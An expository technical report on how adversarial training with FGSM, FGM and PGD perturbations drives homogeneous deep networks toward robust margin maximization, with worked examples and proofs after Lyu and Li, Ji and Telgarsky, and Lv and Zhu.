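# Robust margin maximization by adversarial training of homogeneous deep networks

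## What are adversarial training, homogeneous networks and margins?

Adversarial training means training a neural network classifier on deliberately distorted inputs so that small distortions no longer change its predictions. A large network can usually fit its training examples in infinitely many ways, and the tendency of the training algorithm to favour some of these solutions without an explicit penalty is called implicit bias. This report covers the implicit bias of adversarial training, including which solutions it favours and how hard the resulting networks are to fool. The known theorems mostly concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by one number multiplies the output by a power of that number. Their conclusions are about margins, which measure how far the outputs on the training examples are from having the wrong sign.

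### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction worst for the model. If a linear classifier has weights $w$, moving each input coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the output by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can grow with the number of pixels, which is why moving each pixel by only $\varepsilon$ can cause so many errors.

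To write down the defence, take training examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and a network with parameters $\theta$ and output $f(\theta;x)$. The sign of the output is the predicted class, so $y_i f(\theta;x_i)$ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Training minimizes a loss that shrinks as this product grows, here the exponential loss $\ell(q)=e^{-q}$. Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst perturbation $\delta_i$ of each example:

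$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \; \ell\big(y_i f(\theta;x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max form central to the field. The inner maximization attacks a given network, and the outer minimization trains a network to withstand the attack. If the sum above falls below 1, every term is below 1, and no allowed perturbation can change the predicted class of any training example. This guarantee assumes that the inner maximization finds the true maximum.

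For a linear classifier, the maximum loss over allowed perturbations can be computed exactly. The worst perturbation lowers $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle$ by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $w$, which is $\|w\|_1$ when the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) and $\|w\|_2$ when it applies to Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm). *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula and refers to adversarial training as robust empirical risk minimization. Deep networks have no such formula in general, so practitioners approximate the maximum.

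The approximations that matter here start from $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every coordinate by the full allowance: $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. The fast gradient method (FGM) moves the input a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient: $\delta=\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$. With $g=(3,-4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, FGSM gives $(0.5,-0.5)$ and FGM gives $(0.3,-0.4)$. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, derive both formulas by replacing the loss with its linear approximation around $x$ and maximizing that, under an $\ell_\infty$ limit in one case and an $\ell_2$ limit in the other. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient each time and returns the result to the allowed region $B$ whenever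 a step leaves it:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_B$ denotes the projection.

One-step attacks are weak by current standards, though *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that FGM still works very well against undefended networks. The case for PGD is empirical. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Gradient methods are therefore unlikely to find a much worse perturbation, though Mądry and colleagues concede that one may exist.

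### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if $f(\alpha\theta;x)=\alpha^L f(\theta;x)$ for every $\alpha>0$ and every input. Take a two-layer network built from the ReLU function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, with inputs $x=(x_1,x_2)$:

$$f(\theta;x)=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1\cdot x)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\cdot x).$$

With $v_1=1$, $w_1=(1,0)$, $v_2=-1$ and $w_2=(0,1)$, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At the input $(3,1)$ the output is $3-1=2$. Doubling every parameter changes the first neuron's contribution to $2\cdot 6=12$ and the second's to $-2\cdot 2=-4$. The output becomes 8, four times the old output, so the order is 2. The decision boundary does not move. At $(2,2)$, for example, which lies on the boundary, the output stays 0.

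The same reasoning applies to deeper networks. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, point out that fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with an order equal to the number of layers. Since multiplying the output by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, the predicted classes depend only on the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, observe that resistance to attack also depends only on this direction. The loss, however, depends on scale. In the example, doubling the parameters cuts the exponential loss at $(3,1)$ from $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$ to $e^{-8}\approx 0.0003$ without making the point harder to attack. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of EMR* (2022) identifies this as a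 weakness of ordinary training, because once the network classifies an example correctly, the loss can keep falling while the boundary stays close to that example.

Several common components break the scaling rule. A bias in the first hidden layer preserves the rule, because $w\cdot x+b$ doubles when $w$ and $b$ double, but a bias in a later layer breaks it. Suppose a two-layer network adds an output bias of 1 to a hidden contribution of $-1$, so that the input lies on the boundary. Doubling all the parameters changes the contribution to $-4$ and the bias to 2, so the output becomes $-2$. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) works through the other cases. A residual connection carries part of the signal past a layer's weights, so scaling those weights does not scale that part. Normalization layers cancel the scale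 of the weights in front of them, while the last layer's weights still scale the output. If such a network also has a learned scale inside the normalization and a bias at the output, its output mixes terms of order two and order one.

Many modern architectures are therefore not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the margin theory for ordinary training to networks that are nearly homogeneous at large parameter values, including many with residual connections.

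### Three quantities that measure different things

Because scaling inflates the output, the raw value of $y_i f(\theta;x_i)$ cannot serve to compare two networks. The normalized margin divides the inflation out:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\min_i \frac{y_i f(\theta;x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

Here and below, $\|\theta\|$ is the Euclidean norm of all parameters together. The robust margin applies the same division to the output at the worst perturbation:

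$$\bar\gamma_\varepsilon(\theta)=\min_i\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{y_i f(\theta;x_i+\delta)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

Both measure output divided by the parameter norm raised to the power $L$. The robust radius of an example $x_i$ is instead a distance in input space, from $x_i$ to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. An attacker has to move the input at least that far to change its classification. Some papers, including *MMA Training* (2018), call this input distance the "margin", which can cause confusion.

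Two small networks show how much the quantities can differ. Network A is the one above, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Network B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, again with output weights $1$ and $-1$. The only training example is $(3,1)$ with label $+1$, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared parameter norm | 4 | 6 |
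| Output at (3,1) | 2 | 2 |
| Normalized margin | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Robust margin, ε = 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Robust radius | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Network A's normalized margin is half again as large as B's, but an attacker must move the input the same distance to fool either network, because A's output is steeper. Lyu and Li note that dividing the normalized margin by a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output changes per unit of input distance, gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. At parameter norm one, this constant is 0.35 for A and 0.24 for B, and the lower bound is 1.41 for both. A larger normalized margin therefore means a larger robust radius only if steepness does not rise with it.

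For a linear classifier $f(w;x)=\langle w,x\rangle$, the steepness of the output in $x$ is always 1 when $\|w\|_2=1$. The normalized margin therefore equals the smallest Euclidean distance from a training example to the boundary, and the robust margin equals that distance minus $\varepsilon$. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, these equalities hold for $\ell_\infty$ distance only if the margins are divided by $\|w\|_1$ instead of $\|w\|_2$. For nonlinear classifiers, no fixed factor converts output into distance.

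### Two optimization problems and their stationary points

The standard margin problem looks for the smallest parameters that give every clean training example an output margin of at least one:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta;x_i)\ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i.$$

The robust-margin problem imposes the condition on the perturbed examples:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y_i f(\theta;x_i+\delta)\ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i.$$

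Lyu and Li give a short proof that minimizing the norm is equivalent to maximizing the margin. If a direction of norm one has normalized margin $\gamma>0$, scaling it by $\alpha$ makes the smallest output $\alpha^L\gamma$, so the constraints hold once $\alpha\ge\gamma^{-1/L}$. The smallest possible value of half the squared norm in that direction is therefore $\tfrac12\gamma^{-2/L}$, which falls as $\gamma$ rises. The same argument works for the robust margin because scaling the parameters multiplies the output at every perturbed point by the same factor. In network A's direction, the minimum is 1 for the standard problem and about 3.4 for the robust problem with $\varepsilon=1$.

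For deep networks the constraints are not convex, and finding the true minimum may be out of reach. The theory works instead with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints. For a problem that minimizes $F(\theta)$ subject to $h_i(\theta)\ge 1$, a point that meets the constraints is a KKT point if there are multipliers $\lambda_i\ge 0$ with

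$$\nabla F(\theta)=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla h_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda_i\,\big(h_i(\theta)-1\big)=0 \;\text{ for all } i.$$

In the first equation, the constraints, each with strength $\lambda_i$, block the move against $\nabla F$ that would lower the objective. The second sets $\lambda_i$ to zero for any constraint that holds with strict inequality, so only examples with margin exactly one contribute. In the standard margin problem, the first equation becomes $\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_i)$, so the parameters are a weighted sum of the network's gradients at those examples. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, so theorists use subgradients there, which are the limits of nearby gradients and the averages of those limits. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) also uses a subgradient of the squared norm, so that the conditions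 cover norms other than the Euclidean one.

A KKT point need not be a minimum. For example, the network $f(\theta;x)=a^2x_1+b^2x_2$ has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and is homogeneous of order 2. With a single example $x=(\tfrac14,1)$ labeled $+1$, the standard margin problem is to minimize $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ subject to $\tfrac14a^2+b^2\ge 1$. This means finding the point nearest the origin that is not inside an ellipse. The minimum value is $\tfrac12$, reached at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. But the far tip of the ellipse, $(2,0)$, also satisfies the KKT conditions, because the objective's gradient there, $(2,0)$, is $\lambda=2$ times the constraint's gradient, $(1,0)$. The objective value at this point is 2, and the normalized margin is a quarter of the best possible. The point is not even a local minimum, because any step along the ellipse leads closer to the origin.

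For linear classifiers, every KKT point of the standard problem is a global minimum because the objective is convex and the constraints are affine (linear plus a constant). *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) relies on this textbook result. For homogeneous networks, the KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum, but Vardi (2022) stresses in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that they are not sufficient even for a local one.

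### Gradient flow and convergence in direction

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal L$. Letting the step size shrink to zero turns the sequence of steps into a continuous path, the gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta(t)}{dt}=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta(t)).$$

Most of the proofs concern this path because it is easier to analyse. The exponential loss is positive at every finite $\theta$ and approaches zero only as the outputs, and with them the parameters, grow without limit, so it has no finite minimiser for the path to reach. The parameters can still converge in direction, which means that $\theta(t)/\|\theta(t)\|$ approaches a fixed vector.

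In the two-parameter network, for example, the relative growth rate of $b$ under gradient flow is four times that of $a$, so by the time $a$ has doubled, $b$ has grown sixteenfold. Starting from $(0.1,0.1)$, the path passes through $(0.2,1.6)$, whose direction is about $(0.12,0.99)$. Both parameters grow forever, and the direction tends to the optimal one, $(0,1)$. If $b$ starts at exactly zero, it stays there, and the direction is that of the inferior KKT point.

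Lyu and Li proved that clean training of homogeneous networks leads the parameter direction to KKT points of the standard margin problem. Lv and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a counterpart for training on FGSM, FGM and PGD perturbations, where the constraints apply to the perturbed examples. Both results concern stationary points of problems that measure margin as output per unit of parameter norm, whereas an attack is measured by how far it moves the input. If adversarial training reaches a KKT point of the robust-margin problem, what does that imply about the network's robustness?

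## Why does ordinary training move toward a margin-maximization problem?

Gradient flow on the exponential loss leads homogeneous networks to KKT points of the standard margin problem, even though the loss contains no margin constraint and no penalty on parameter size. The corresponding theorem for adversarial training builds on the proof of this result.

### The theorem and who proved which part

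Write $q_i(\theta)=y_i f(\theta;x_i)$ for the output margin on example $i$, so that the exponential training loss is $\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i e^{-q_i(\theta)}$. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous of order $L$, and its output depends on the parameters in a reasonably regular way. Kinks such as those of ReLU and max-pooling layers are allowed.
- The loss is the exponential loss or the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-q})$.
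- Training follows gradient flow.
- At some time $t_0$, the total loss is below 1 for the exponential loss, or below $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for the logistic loss.

The thresholds in the last assumption equal the loss on a single example with output zero, so a total loss below the threshold means that the network classifies every training example correctly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) gives the threshold as $1/n$, which is the same condition for the exponential loss averaged over the $n$ examples instead of summed. A network can classify every example correctly and still not meet this condition. For example, ten examples with an output margin of 1 each have a total exponential loss of about 3.7, which is above the threshold of 1.

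Under these assumptions, the loss tends to zero, the parameter norm tends to infinity, and the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ converges. Some positive multiple of the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the standard margin problem.

Lyu and Li proved all of this except that the direction converges. Their result concerns limit points, the directions that the path approaches arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. A path on the unit sphere always has at least one limit point but may have many, and Lyu and Li showed that each is the direction of a KKT point. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, later proved under a slightly stronger regularity assumption that there is only one, so the direction converges. According to Lyu and Li, an earlier analysis by Nacson and colleagues reached the KKT conditions for smooth networks by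 assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the direction converges.

### Why the parameters keep growing

The proof for the exponential loss begins with Euler's identity for homogeneous functions. Differentiating both sides of $q_i(\alpha\theta)=\alpha^L q_i(\theta)$ with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha=1$ gives

$$\langle \nabla q_i(\theta),\theta\rangle = L\,q_i(\theta).$$

For the two-parameter network $a^2x_1+b^2x_2$ and the example $(\tfrac14,1)$, the output margin is $q=\tfrac14a^2+b^2$ and its gradient is $(\tfrac12a,\,2b)$. The inner product of this gradient with $(a,b)$ is $\tfrac12a^2+2b^2$, which equals $2q$.

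Gradient flow moves the parameters with velocity $\dot\theta=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i e^{-q_i}\nabla q_i$. Each example therefore pulls the parameters toward a larger output margin on itself, with a strength of $e^{-q_i}$. Euler's identity turns this into an exact formula for the growth of the norm:

$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta\|^2=\langle\theta,\dot\theta\rangle=L\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i\;\ge\;L\,\mathcal L\log\frac1{\mathcal L}.$$

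The inequality holds because no single term $e^{-q_i}$ exceeds the total loss, so every $q_i$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$. After time $t_0$ the loss is below 1 and still falling, so the right-hand side is positive and the norm grows.

### The smoothed margin never decreases

The normalized margin can fall for short periods during training, and it has kinks wherever a different example becomes the one with the smallest output margin. Lyu and Li therefore work with a smoothed margin,

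$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The loss is at least as large as its largest term and at most $n$ times as large. Taking logarithms shows that the smoothed margin is at most $\log n/\|\theta\|^L$ below the normalized margin. With 10,000 examples and $\|\theta\|^L=1000$, the gap is at most about 0.0092, and it shrinks to zero as the norm grows. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* uses the same approximation for margins in other norms.

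To see that $\tilde\gamma$ cannot fall, differentiate its logarithm along the flow:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{-\,d\mathcal L/dt}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}-L\,\frac{\langle\theta,\dot\theta\rangle}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

Because the flow follows the negative gradient, the loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$. The growth inequality above also bounds the first denominator by $\langle\theta,\dot\theta\rangle/L$. Substituting both gives

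$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma\;\ge\;L\left(\frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2}{\langle\theta,\dot\theta\rangle}-\frac{\langle\theta,\dot\theta\rangle}{\|\theta\|^2}\right)\;\ge\;0.$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\langle\theta,\dot\theta\rangle^2\le\|\theta\|^2\|\dot\theta\|^2$. Equality holds only if the velocity $\dot\theta$ is parallel to the parameter vector $\theta$, which means the direction of $\theta$ is not changing. So at almost every moment after $t_0$, the smoothed margin strictly increases whenever the direction is changing. The same argument works for ReLU networks, with subgradients in place of gradients.

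Monotonicity also explains why the loss goes to zero. Lyu and Li combine it with the growth inequality to obtain

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac1{\mathcal L}\;\ge\;L^2\,\tilde\gamma(t_0)^{2/L}\Big(\log\frac1{\mathcal L}\Big)^{2-2/L}.$$

For $L\ge1$ the right-hand side does not shrink as the loss falls, so $1/\mathcal L$ grows without limit. The outputs, and therefore the norm, must also grow without limit. A more careful argument shows that the norm grows in proportion to $(\log t)^{1/L}$.

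A margin that never falls need not reach its largest possible value. *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, which also gives a short Cauchy–Schwarz proof of the monotonicity result, explains the difference from the linear case. For a linear classifier, each unit of added norm raises $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ by at least the best margin that any direction can achieve, which pushes the margin toward that maximum. For a homogeneous network of higher order, the proof guarantees only that each unit added to $\|\theta\|^L$ raises $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ by at least the current smoothed margin, which keeps the margin from falling but does not force it to the maximum.

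### From alignment to the KKT conditions

Let $\beta$ be the cosine of the angle between the parameter vector $\theta$ and the negative gradient $\dot\theta$. In terms of $\beta$, the inequality for the smoothed margin becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma\;\ge\;L\left(\frac1{\beta^2}-1\right)\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|.$$

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest normalized margin on the unit sphere, which is finite, while $\log\|\theta\|$ grows without bound. If $\beta$ stayed below 0.9 from some time on, the factor in brackets would be at least 0.23, and the smoothed margin would grow at least as fast as $\|\theta\|^{0.23L}$ and eventually exceed this limit. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, so the parameters and the negative gradient must point in almost the same direction at some arbitrarily late times in training.

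The two-parameter network shows this happening. With the single example $(\tfrac14,1)$, the smoothed and the normalized margin coincide, and the largest possible value is 1. Starting from $(0.1,0.1)$, gradient flow passes through these points:

| Parameters $(a,b)$ | Smoothed margin | Cosine $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.625 | 0.857 |
| (0.2, 1.6) | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| (0.3, 8.1) | 0.999 | 0.9996 |

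Alignment matters because it is almost the same thing as the first KKT condition. If $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$ point in exactly the same direction, then

$$\theta=\frac{\|\theta\|}{\|\dot\theta\|}\,\dot\theta=\sum_i\underbrace{\frac{\|\theta\|}{\|\dot\theta\|}\,e^{-q_i}}_{\text{multiplier of example } i}\nabla q_i(\theta).$$

The parameter vector is now a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples, with nonnegative weights, as the standard margin problem requires. These weights, the multipliers, are proportional to $e^{-q_i}$, which measures how strongly each example affects the parameters. Dividing $\theta$ by $q_{\min}^{1/L}$, where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest output margin, makes that margin exactly one and scales all the multipliers by the same factor.

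When the alignment is only approximate, the KKT conditions hold only approximately. Lyu and Li bound the error in the first condition by a constant times $\sqrt{1-\beta}$, and the error in the second, which concerns examples with margins above one, by a constant divided by $\log(1/\mathcal L)$. Both errors go to zero along a sequence of increasingly late times at which the alignment approaches exact.

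Lyu and Li must also show that every limit point of the direction has well-aligned moments close to it. They take a time when the direction is near the limit point and then consider a short stretch of training in which $\log\|\theta\|$ increases by a small amount. The direction can move only a proportionally small distance in that stretch. Late in training, the smoothed margin can also rise very little further, so the stretch must contain a well-aligned moment.

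A limit of approximate KKT points is a true KKT point only if the constraints satisfy a regularity condition. Some direction of movement must raise the output margin of every example whose constraint is tight. The direction $\theta$ does this, because Euler's identity implies that moving along it raises each of these margins at the rate $L>0$.

### Why the examples with the smallest margins dominate

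As the norm grows, small differences in normalized margin become large differences in $e^{-q_i}$. Suppose two examples have normalized margins of 0.5 and 0.6. When $\|\theta\|^L=10$, $e^{-q_i}$ for the second example is about 37% of its value for the first. When $\|\theta\|^L=100$, it is less than 0.005%. The examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors in the linear case, therefore come to contribute almost all of the negative gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) used this observation to explain why gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the maximum-margin direction.

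A small linear problem can be solved exactly. Take two examples labeled $+1$, at $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and start the weights at zero. Gradient flow on the exponential loss gives

$$w_1(t)=\log(1+t),\qquad w_2(t)=\tfrac12\log(1+4t).$$

The solution of the standard margin problem is $\hat w=(1,\tfrac12)$, where both examples have margin exactly one. The direction of $w(t)$ converges to that of $\hat w$, because $w_1$ grows like $\log t$ and $w_2$ like $\tfrac12\log t$. The pulls of the two examples are $1/(1+t)$ and $1/(1+4t)$, so their ratio tends to 4. The KKT multipliers have the same ratio, since $\hat w = 1\cdot(1,0)+\tfrac14\cdot(0,2)$.

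The output margins of the two examples both grow without limit, but their difference converges to $\log 4\approx1.39$. The normalized margins therefore become equal, but the difference still determines the ratio of the multipliers. A third example at $(2,2)$, also labeled $+1$, would have margin 3 at $\hat w$, so its pull would fall like $1/t^3$ while the pulls of the other two fall like $1/t$. It may influence early training, but its multiplier in the limit is zero.

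### Why the direction converges

The direction of the parameters can fail to converge even when the margin keeps rising. Lyu and Li constructed an example using a homogeneous function of three parameters, based on a known "Mexican hat" function. Its surface has a spiral groove that winds ever more tightly toward a circle. Gradient flow follows the groove, so the direction goes around the circle forever and every point of the circle is a limit point. The normalized margin still converges, and all of these points have the same normalized margin. The function is infinitely differentiable, so smoothness alone does not guarantee that the direction converges.

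Ji and Telgarsky point out that if a classifier's predictions kept changing during training, its generalization and stability under attack could keep changing too. They exclude this possibility by assuming that the network's output is definable in an o-minimal structure. Such a structure is a collection of sets that is closed under finite unions, intersections, complements, products and projections, and whose members on the real line are all finite unions of points and intervals. The sine function on the whole line is not definable, because its zeros form an infinite set of isolated points. The Mexican hat function is not definable either, because it contains a sine that oscillates infinitely often near the circle.

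The assumption excludes few neural networks. Wilkie proved in 1996 that an o-minimal structure exists that contains both the polynomials and the exponential function. Fully connected, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers are all definable in it, as are the exponential and logistic losses. Earlier convergence results for definable functions did not apply because they covered either analytic functions, which excludes ReLU, or structures in which functions grow no faster than polynomials, which excludes the exponential. Ji and Telgarsky therefore had to rework much of this theory for functions that have kinks and whose parameters go to infinity.

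Their proof measures the length $\zeta(t)$ of the curve that $\theta/\|\theta\|$ traces on the unit sphere. Let $a$ be the value to which the smoothed margin converges. Definability yields an increasing function $\Psi$ with $\Psi(0)=0$ such that, late in training,

$$\frac{d\zeta}{dt}\;\le\;-c\,\frac{d}{dt}\Psi\big(a-\tilde\gamma\big)$$

for some constant $c>0$. Any movement of the direction must therefore come with a corresponding rise in the smoothed margin. Integrating from a late time $t_1$ shows that the remaining length is at most $c\,\Psi(a-\tilde\gamma(t_1))$, which is finite. A curve of finite length has an end point, so the direction converges, and so does the normalized output on every training example.

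Lyu and Li's argument guarantees close alignment between $\theta$ and the negative gradient of the loss only at a sequence of times, and the angle between them could grow in between. Ji and Telgarsky also showed that this angle tends to zero along the whole path if the gradients of the outputs with respect to the parameters are locally Lipschitz, meaning that they have no jumps and change at a bounded rate near each point. This result covers networks with squared ReLU units, but not ordinary ReLU networks, whose gradients jump when a neuron switches on or off.

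### What the theorem leaves open

Actual training takes discrete steps, usually on random batches of examples. Lyu and Li extended their result to gradient descent with small steps, but only for networks that are twice differentiable in the parameters, which rules out ReLU. In *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) removed this restriction for constant step sizes and random batches. They showed that the normalized parameters approach the set of KKT directions, although they may not converge to a single one. Their result assumes that the normalized margin stays above some positive number from some step onward, which is a stronger assumption than a condition at a single step.

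Lyu and Li's experiments with stochastic gradient descent agree with the theory. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the normalized margin kept rising long after the networks had fitted every training image. With a constant learning rate, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. For these figures, they divided the margin by the product of the layer norms, which suits networks whose layers scale separately.

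The theorem also does not explain how the network comes to classify every example correctly. Vardi notes that the result holds for every initialization from which gradient flow reaches a small loss, but from some initializations it never does. If no neuron in a two-layer ReLU network is active on any training example, the gradient is zero and the parameters do not change. Ji and Telgarsky suggest that other theories, such as those for very wide networks, could cover the early phase, with theirs applying once the loss is below the threshold.

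Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2020), in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?*, analyzed one case from random initialization to zero loss. Their data form four tight, well-separated clusters, two per class. Each hidden neuron initially responds to roughly half of the examples, and for any given example, a wide enough network has many neurons whose first update helps classify it correctly. With high probability, a single gradient step then makes the loss small enough that further steps drive it to zero. The required width grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples and the input dimension. However, their proof keeps the output weights fixed and smooths the kink in the ReLU. The smoothing makes the network slightly non-homogeneous, so the margin theorem does not apply directly.

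The theorem does not determine which KKT point training will reach. The only general guarantee about the point's quality comes from monotonicity, which ensures that the final normalized margin is at least as large as the smoothed margin at time $t_0$. In the two-parameter network, training from $(a,0)$ with $a\neq0$ leads to the inferior KKT point, even though this start satisfies all the assumptions because its loss $e^{-a^2/4}$ is below 1.

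Lyu and Li describe such a point, for smooth networks, as the maximum-margin linear classifier on a fixed list of features for each input. These features are the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, evaluated at the limiting direction. At the direction $(1,0)$, the example $(\tfrac14,1)$ has features $(\tfrac12,0)$. The second feature is zero because $b$ is zero, so a linear classifier on these features cannot use the second input coordinate, although the network could achieve four times the margin by using it. The limiting direction is optimal for the features that training produced, and those features depend on where training started.

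## What changes when the training examples are adversarial?

In adversarial training, the training inputs depend on the network's parameters, because each update can change the worst perturbation of each example. The theorem for clean training assumes fixed inputs, but it extends fully to adversarial training if the attack always finds the exact worst perturbation, because the worst-case output is also a homogeneous function of the parameters. For FGSM, FGM and PGD, the proof needs extra conditions on how the perturbations change during training.

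### Lv and Zhu's theorem

Lv and Zhu studied gradient flow on homogeneous networks trained with FGSM, FGM and PGD perturbations bounded in $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. They proved that the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point of a constrained problem that maximizes the margin on the adversarial examples. The result does not require linearly separable data. The conference page spells the first author's name Lyu, so some papers cite the work as Lyu and Zhu. Bochen Lyu is a different person from Kaifeng Lyu, whose theorem covers training on clean examples.

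Tsilivis and colleagues restate the theorem for the exact worst perturbation, with these assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous, and its output is locally Lipschitz in the parameters.
- Training follows gradient flow on the exponential loss at the worst perturbation of each example.
- At all times, the perturbation of each example is scale-invariant, so multiplying all parameters by a positive number leaves it unchanged.
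- The adversarial loss tends to zero.

The parameters then converge in direction to a KKT point of the robust-margin problem. With a weaker attack, the constraints apply only at the perturbed inputs that the attack produces. These match the robust-margin constraints only where the attack finds the worst perturbation. Otherwise, other perturbations of the same training example may still cause a misclassification.

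The last assumption limits the perturbation radius. Suppose two examples with opposite labels are so close that some input $x'$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of both. If the network's output at $x'$ is $u$, the adversarial losses of the two examples are at least $e^{-u}$ and $e^{u}$. These add up to at least 2 for every $u$, so no network can bring the adversarial loss to zero. Examples with opposite labels must therefore be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the network must be flexible enough to separate the regions around them.

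### Which attacks are scale-invariant?

Homogeneity holds at every input, so the output's gradient with respect to the input scales in the same way as the output:

$$\nabla_x f(\alpha\theta;x)=\alpha^L\,\nabla_x f(\theta;x).$$

The attacks use the gradient of the loss, which is $g(\theta;x)=-y\,e^{-y f(\theta;x)}\,\nabla_x f(\theta;x)$ for the exponential loss. Scaling the parameters by $\alpha$ changes it to

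$$g(\alpha\theta;x)=c\,g(\theta;x),\qquad c=\alpha^L e^{-(\alpha^L-1)\,y f(\theta;x)}>0.$$

The factor $c$ is always positive, though it can be extremely small. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and $\mathrm{sign}(cg)=\mathrm{sign}(g)$. FGM divides the gradient by its length, and $cg/\|cg\|_2=g/\|g\|_2$. Both perturbations are therefore scale-invariant wherever the gradient exists and is not zero. This holds for any loss that strictly decreases in $yf$, including the logistic loss.

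For PGD, the proof goes by induction over the steps of the attack. It compares two runs, one on the parameters $\theta$ and one on $\alpha\theta$, with the same starting point and step size. If both runs are at the same input after $t$ steps, their gradients there differ only by a positive factor. The sign function or the normalization removes this factor, which may vary from step to step, so both runs take the same step. The projection back to the allowed region does not involve the parameters, so both runs are again at the same input after $t+1$ steps. The starting point can be random as long as it does not depend on the parameters.

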